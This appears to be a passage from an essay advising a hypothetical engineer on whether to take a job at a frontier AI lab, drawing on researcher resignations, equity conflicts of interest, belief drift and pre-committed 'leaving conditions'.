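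Zarkesh was surprised by how much his views shifted after he left. *Anthropic前研究员公开信爆火* (杨, 2026) summarises his explanation that a bias is harder to notice when the clever, well-meaning people around you share it. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈*, he had called the company's culture a "hive mind" while he still worked there, but didn't realise how its distrust was turning potential partners into enemies. He now thinks he judged OpenAI's Sam Altman too harshly.

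This is good evidence that surroundings matter, but it doesn't show which of Zarkesh's surroundings misled him. He had hundreds of conversations with staff at other labs, AI safety people and journalists in the three months after he left. They could have influenced him just as his colleagues had, although he already had doubts when he resigned.

### New evidence or new friends?

Ruth might also change her mind for good reasons, because she would see how the lab behaved when a safeguard was late and how fast its methods were really improving. Carlsmith makes this point about his own move to Anthropic. He published his main views before joining and plans to stay in touch with people who disagree with the company, but he doesn't want to rule out learning something that brings him closer to his colleagues' views.

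A simple calculation shows how much weight Ruth should give to her own later opinion. Suppose she starts with a 52% credence that her job is harmful. If the job is good, there is an 80% chance that she will approve of it after a year. If it is harmful, there is still a 60% chance, because of the pull of her surroundings. If she does approve, her credence in harm should fall only to

(0.52 × 0.6) / (0.52 × 0.6 + 0.48 × 0.8) ≈ 45%

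Without that pull, she might have had only a 20% chance of approving of a harmful job, and her approval should then have lowered her credence that the job was harmful to 21%. If she turns against the job despite the pull, that credence should rise to 68%. So a change of mind that goes against her interests deserves more weight than one that suits them. The percentages are invented, and they assume that everyone who influences Ruth likes the lab. If half her friends were campaigners against it, her turning against the job would be weaker evidence of harm.

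She can also ask what changed her mind. If she can name a measurement or a decision, and would have agreed a year earlier that it mattered, she has probably learned something. If her opinion has changed but the reasons she first wrote down haven't, drift is more likely. The bargaining experiments are a reason to write those down before she starts, along with the weaknesses in the case for whichever job she prefers.

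Secrecy makes this check harder. In November Jacob Coxon said a chart from Anthropic's presentation to investors was a major factor in his decision to resign. Infobae's *Un exinvestigador de Anthropic dijo que un gráfico de su salida a* (2026) describes it as a rising line showing how much pretraining efficiency for code improved between July 2024 and October 2026. If efficiency improves fourfold, a company can train the same model with a quarter of the computing power. Coxon took the curve to mean that progress was accelerating.

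The chart's vertical axis has no numbers, and a footnote says the points are only illustrative and based on internal approximations. Omar Khattab of MIT said this made the chart literally devoid of content, while a former Anthropic employee called the footnote standard legal wording and took the chart seriously. Coxon knows the real figures but says he won't break his confidentiality agreement. He may well have had an excellent reason to change his mind, but outsiders can't check it. Ruth would be in the same position, so she should find at least one colleague who sees the same data and tends to disagree with her.

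### Should staff refuse shares?

Commenters who argued with Carlsmith under his essay were especially worried about his shares in Anthropic. One critic thought refusing them was among the most basic precautions for a job like his, which involves deciding how Claude should behave. Someone who may have to conclude that a model is unsafe shouldn't stand to lose a lot of money by saying so.

An Anthropic employee who holds shares in the company replied that the shares barely affect his decisions. He doesn't notice himself thinking about them when he argues internally for something that would cost the company money. He attributes his biases much more to his social circle, his stable high-status job and the pleasure of being in the know. He has also made a legally binding pledge to give half of his shares to charity. Another reader answered that people aren't aware of everything that influences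 them. The experiments support this, since the auditors were biased even when they earned more for being accurate.

Carlsmith agrees that the conflict of interest is real, and that it could bias his beliefs or give him a reason to want things that are bad for the world. He accepted the shares anyway, at least for now. His reasons include how much he could donate, as well as freedom, security, help for his family and perhaps children, and he says that some of these aren't altruistic. To limit the damage, he intends to manage his finances so that he could comfortably leave or see the shares lose their value.

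He is also unsure which rule would be best for everyone. If only safety staff refused shares, and the company didn't make up the difference in cash, they would earn far less than people in capabilities roles, and fewer good researchers would choose safety. Paying them the value of the shares in cash would avoid this. They would still fear losing a good salary if they left, but they would have less to lose than employees with shares if the company slowed down.

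The conflict became easier to see when Anthropic went public on 19 November. Its shares sold at $83 in the offering, opened at $111.50, fell below $83 on 24 November and closed at $91.88 three days later, according to Infobae's *Estudiantes prometieron en 2009 donar el 10% de sueldo* (2026). An employee's 10,000 shares would have lost more than $280,000 in value in under a week. WFTV's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reports that the company has 5,300 employees, many of whom will become millionaires, and that many can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring.

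People who plan to give their money away still have a conflict of interest. Anthropic's seven founders have promised to donate 80% of their shares, but someone who thinks their donations will save lives has an unselfish reason to want a high share price, and may find that reason harder to distrust than greed.

The fear of losing shares can also keep people quiet after they leave. OpenAI used to ask departing employees to sign agreements not to criticize it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of AI 2027, refused to sign, although by his account the shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI later said it wouldn't take anyone's shares.

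Ruth wouldn't be judging whether models are safe, so the case for refusing shares is weaker for her than for Carlsmith. But she might still have to decide whether to report something or resign. If the lab let her take more of her pay in cash rather than shares, that would be worth a fairly large cut in total pay.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon, a 27-year-old British mathematician, worked in commodity trading before joining OpenAI in 2023. He did pretraining research there and moved to Anthropic in May 2026, believing that it was more open about safety. According to Mint's *Who is Jacob Coxon?*, events such as the attack on Hugging Face then changed his view. He raised his concerns with his managers and considered moving to a safety role, but decided that even safety work there would make him "complicit in the race". He also talked to Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI over similar worries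 and, fairly predictably, told him that quitting was right.

Coxon announced his resignation on 8 September, after about three years at the two companies. He had been at Anthropic for four months and left two months before any of his shares would have started to vest (become his own), according to Axios' *Scoop*. He said both companies were racing towards AI that improves itself and were "gambling with our lives".

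His argument was narrower than many headlines suggested. He thought the companies' safety work couldn't withstand the pressure to compete, but The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out that he didn't call it fake. He also thought private companies shouldn't make such decisions alone. He told Axios he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its rivals, but a company under pressure to race would eventually have to cut corners. In his view, excessive fear of OpenAI and China helped justify pushing ahead.

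Giving up the Anthropic shares makes Coxon more credible, because he had nothing to gain from the company's success and lost money by leaving. But he kept his shares in OpenAI. NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro* reports that at Stanford University on 9 November he agreed that they were "blood money" and explained, "I like money, bro." A few days later he promised to give their whole value to AI safety organisations, according to The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026). Outsiders can rationalise too, since Coxon needed several days of public ridicule to act on what he had already said about his OpenAI shares.

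Coxon also told the Stanford audience that he wasn't sure he had been right to leave and might go back to a lab. He wondered whether he would have had more effect by staying to do safety research. He didn't say he should have stayed in pretraining, so his doubts give Ruth no reason to take the job. By 19 November he was planning to work for a non-profit and thought that only political action could slow the companies.

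### Two who stayed and one who left

Marks and Evan Hubinger publicly agreed with much of what Coxon said about the danger, and both kept their jobs at Anthropic. But they do safety work, while Coxon worked on pretraining. If alignment researchers leave, a lab may move just as fast and understand less about what it is building, whereas a pretraining researcher who leaves slows it down slightly. All three could be acting consistently with the same beliefs.

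Bilal Chughtai's departure tests that distinction because he was a safety researcher too. He worked on alignment at Google DeepMind, and about a week after Coxon, he announced that he had left. Asianet Newsable reports that he called current knowledge of how to train AI systems to want what people want "extremely rudimentary" and said capabilities were improving much faster than alignment research. He asked the companies to coordinate and end a "manic race".

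Chughtai's reasons are close to Hubinger's public views, but he drew the opposite conclusion about where to work. Leaving a safety team doesn't slow capabilities research. Chughtai's departure makes sense if he can do better work elsewhere, if he thinks his presence made the company look more trustworthy than it was, or if he wanted to speak more freely.

Another safety researcher, Mrinank Sharma, had left Anthropic in February. He wrote that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", according to Global News, and he planned to write and study poetry. His case differs from Coxon's because he was worried about several crises besides AI and also wanted a different life.

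### What the resignations changed

Coxon's post had more than 115 million views within days. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of public attention to AI risk, which grew further when the heads of the labs called for a slower pace. In October the speaker of New York's City Council asked Coxon to testify at a hearing while the council considered new AI safety bills.

Nobody has shown that any lab or government changed a decision because Coxon resigned. Amodei published his essay on slowing down four days after the resignation, but the industry was already moving that way. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* notes that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the day before Coxon's post that he expected developers to slow down voluntarily. The training pauses at OpenAI followed security incidents. California's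 November lawsuit against OpenAI relied partly on the attack on Hugging Face, according to Asianet Newsable's *After Blockbuster Anthropic IPO, OpenAI Wants AI Rivals To Agree On Development*.

He may still have had an effect that is hard to trace. Coxon says the labs talk about slowing down only to appease their employees and prevent a mass exodus. If he is right, the fear of further resignations has at least changed what executives say, though by his account not what they do. He offered this as his own interpretation of their motives.

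Ruth shouldn't expect anything like this if she quits. Coxon was leaving the lab with the best reputation for safety, after a summer of alarming incidents, and senior colleagues backed him. Most people who resign get only a few kind messages. For an ordinary engineer, the case for leaving has to rest on the work she would stop doing and what she would do instead.

### Writing leaving conditions

A leaving condition is an event or finding, written down in advance, on which a person has decided to quit or change role. Ruth should write hers down before she accepts the offer, while she has no colleagues to disappoint and no shares to lose.

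The event should be something she can observe and can't easily argue about. Carlsmith says he would see it as a strong reason to leave if he couldn't do the public writing he wanted, and that he would leave if he concluded that joining was a mistake. Both conditions depend on how he feels later, which drift affects. The event should also be much more likely if the job is harmful than if it is fine. "The lab releases a more powerful model" is no use because it will happen either way.

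Ruth might write these three:

| Event | What she does | Why this event |
|---|---|---|
| The lab starts a pretraining run without a safeguard that it had promised in writing to finish first | Asks within a week to leave the run, and resigns if she is still on it after 30 days | The lab itself had said that the safeguard was necessary |
| Over three months, more than a quarter of her hours go to improving AI research assistants | Asks for other work, and resigns if the share is still above a quarter 60 days later | This could speed up the field far more than the job she agreed to |
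| Two of the lab's main rivals accept a limit on training that outsiders can check, and her lab hasn't joined within 90 days | Resigns by the next review | The lab can no longer say that nobody else would slow down |

She would see the first event at work, the second in her calendar and the third in the news. She also needs regular review dates, because if an event builds up slowly, no single moment may seem like the time to act. If she starts on 1 February 2027, she could review her decision every 1 August and 1 February, writing down a new estimate of harm before rereading the old one.

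The dates shouldn't depend on when her shares vest. If she has $800,000 in shares that vest every three months over four years, the next $50,000 is never more than three months away, so she will always have a reason to wait a little longer.

Someone outside the lab should have a copy of the conditions and put the review dates in their own calendar. A former colleague from the cloud company would do, if they hold no shares in the lab and don't mind an awkward conversation. Ruth can show them the conditions before she joins, while she has no secrets to keep. Once she has joined, even saying that the first event has happened could reveal something confidential. That person could instead ask whether she has done everything she promised. She could probably answer without giving details, but she should check her contract.

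She also needs enough money to leave. If she spends $9,000 a month and might take six months to find another job, she needs $54,000 in cash, not counting shares she can't sell yet. Her spending matters more than her savings, because if she buys a house that only a lab salary can pay for, $54,000 won't last six months and the evaluator's salary may no longer be enough. Expert 4 also advises keeping friends who worry about AI and continuing to read new work on its risks, and would support a capabilities job taken to build skills only if the person did both.

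### When the condition is met

The obvious objection is that people reinterpret their conditions when the time comes. An engineer might accept a safeguard as "substantially finished", or reach a quarter of her hours by including meetings that don't really count. Anthropic wrote down when it would pause and then rewrote the policy, even though many people were watching. Rotblat kept working on the atomic bomb after he began to doubt that Germany would build one in time. A lone engineer whose conditions are in a private document will find them easier to reinterpret than either Anthropic or Rotblat did.

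This is a good reason not to rely on conditions alone, but they still help. Without them, Ruth would have to notice that something had changed, decide that it mattered and decide to leave, all while she had reasons not to. Conditions mean she at least has to explain to another person why the words no longer mean what they used to. She can make that explanation harder by writing down the excuses she expects to use. She could also let her friend decide whether an event has happened, wherever the facts are public.

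Conditions can also be wrong. If a supplier delivers a part late and the safeguard is ready on day 31, resigning would be silly. Ruth should be able to change her conditions, but only at a review, with her friend's agreement, and with a three-month wait before the change takes effect, so that she can't rewrite a condition in the week it would force her to leave.

Ruth could also set a fixed term, which doesn't depend on any event. She could decide to leave after two years unless she and her friend both think she would accept the same job again, knowing what she knows by then. Expert 1 would most like alignment researchers to spend some time at labs and some outside them, and a term would make Ruth do the same. She would also have to find a reason to stay, whereas most employees only look for a reason to leave.
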